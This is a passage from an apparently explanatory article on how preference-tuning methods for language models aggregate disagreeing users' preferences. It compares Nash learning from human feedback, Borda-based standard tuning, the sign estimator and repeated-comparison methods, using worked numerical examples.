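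A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other policy, rather than giving responses scores. Without a limit on how far training can change the model, this is the voting rule known as maximal lotteries. For the three dice that beat one another in a circle, the rule picks each die a third of the time, because any other mixture would lose more often than it won against one of the dice.

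The guarantee follows from how far the logistic curve can bend. When β is 5, a policy's win rate against a rival, minus one half, is at most 1.25 times the policy's own average utility minus 0.493 times the rival's. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so 1.25 times the Nash policy's average utility must be at least 0.493 times the best policy's. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.53, times the Nash policy's.

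Standard preference tuning fits one reward model to everyone's answers, as if they came from a single user. It then ranks responses by their Borda scores. If there is no limit on how far tuning can change the language model, the distortion is at least about β when β is large. It is never more than the square of the lowest possible distortion, an upper bound of 6.4 when β is 5.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the error. One type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, while medium ones have an average of 1. But medium summaries win 50.3 per cent of their comparisons with each of the others, so standard tuning favours them. Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards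 from a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. The answer with the highest Borda score was no political group's favourite, and a moderate change in how often each answer appeared as the alternative in comparisons changed which answer ranked first.

The losses can be far worse when training has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it usually does. This case, adapted from the proof by Gölz and colleagues, has a β of 10 and three possible responses:

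| Response | Value to 0.02% of users | Value to everyone else | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0 | 1 | 0.9998 |
| Adequate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Niche | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 |

Suppose nearly every comparison in the data is with the excellent response. The niche response beats it slightly more often than the adequate one does, so the reward model scores the niche response higher. If the starting model almost never writes the excellent response, training can do little except shift probability from the adequate response to the niche one. The adequate response is 500 times better on average. It also wins 73 per cent of direct comparisons with the niche response, but the data contain too few of these to affect the scores.

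In general, the distortion of standard tuning can grow exponentially with β under such limits, and it can be unbounded if some pairings are chosen much more often than others. Nash learning's guarantee holds in all these cases. These are worst-case results, however, and don't measure how much real users lose. The exponential result also depends on a mismatch between the responses people compared and the ones the model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard tuning can be when the two match.

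### Learning more about each user

Shirali and colleagues show that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, but that knowing which answers came from the same person helps. If each comparison comes with a second one by the same user, engineers can approximately correct direct preference optimisation for disagreement between users. If every type of user judges every pair, an exact correction is possible, but it learns only from pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that no exact direct method can use the other pairs, so engineers who want an exact result from all the data must train a separate reward model for each type.

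Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep the data anonymous and instead assume that users' opinions are spread symmetrically around the average. For every user who likes a response more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. Under this assumption, whichever of two responses wins most of their comparisons also has the higher average utility. Standard tuning can still get the order wrong because it fits the exact win rates, which gives less weight to users with strong preferences. The sign estimator is fitted only to rank the more popular response in each pair higher.

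In a test with simulated people modelled on real users, the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent, even though the simulation did not impose symmetry. The estimator learns slowly, since halving its error takes about eight times as many comparisons. It also recovers an order rather than amounts, and it can fail badly when opinions are lopsided. Suppose 70 per cent of users prefer a response by 1 unit and 30 per cent prefer the alternative by 10. With a β of 1, the response wins 51 per cent of comparisons, so the estimator ranks it first, even though it leaves users 2.3 units worse off on average than the alternative would.

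Asking the same user to repeat a comparison can deal with lopsided opinions. One answer shows only which response she chose, but several show how consistently she chooses it, and so how strong her preference is. One method in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) gives a user who chooses the same response three times out of three a score of 1 + ½ + ⅓, or 1.83. A user who chooses it twice and the alternative once gets 1 + ½ − 1, or 0.5. Dividing by β converts the scores to utility. The consistent user counts 3.7 times as much as the other, compared with three times as much if we subtracted losses from wins. This extra weight offsets the flattening of the curve.

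More repeats make the correction more accurate. For a user who chooses one response 90 per cent of the time, the true gap is 2.20 divided by β. The average score is 0.80 with one comparison, 1.44 with three and 2.01 with ten. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must detect. Making Δ ten times smaller therefore adds a roughly fixed number of repeats, but also requires about 100 times as many users. Another of their methods chooses the number of repeats at random, so that most users answer only a few times and the average number of repeats stays constant as Δ shrinks.

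Current data fall well short of this. One Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, and those votes were rarely repeats of the same comparison. The theory also assumes that β is known and that each repeat is independent of the last. A person who remembers her first answer may give it again, which would make a weak preference look strong.

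All these methods also assume that everyone has the same β. Suppose two users care equally about an improvement, but one reads carefully and chooses the better response 88 per cent of the time, while the other hurries and chooses it 73 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula makes the first user's gap twice as large as the second's, and repeating the comparison would not correct this. The common unit between people therefore depends on assuming that equally consistent choices reflect equally strong preferences, which is as disputable as the zero-one rule.
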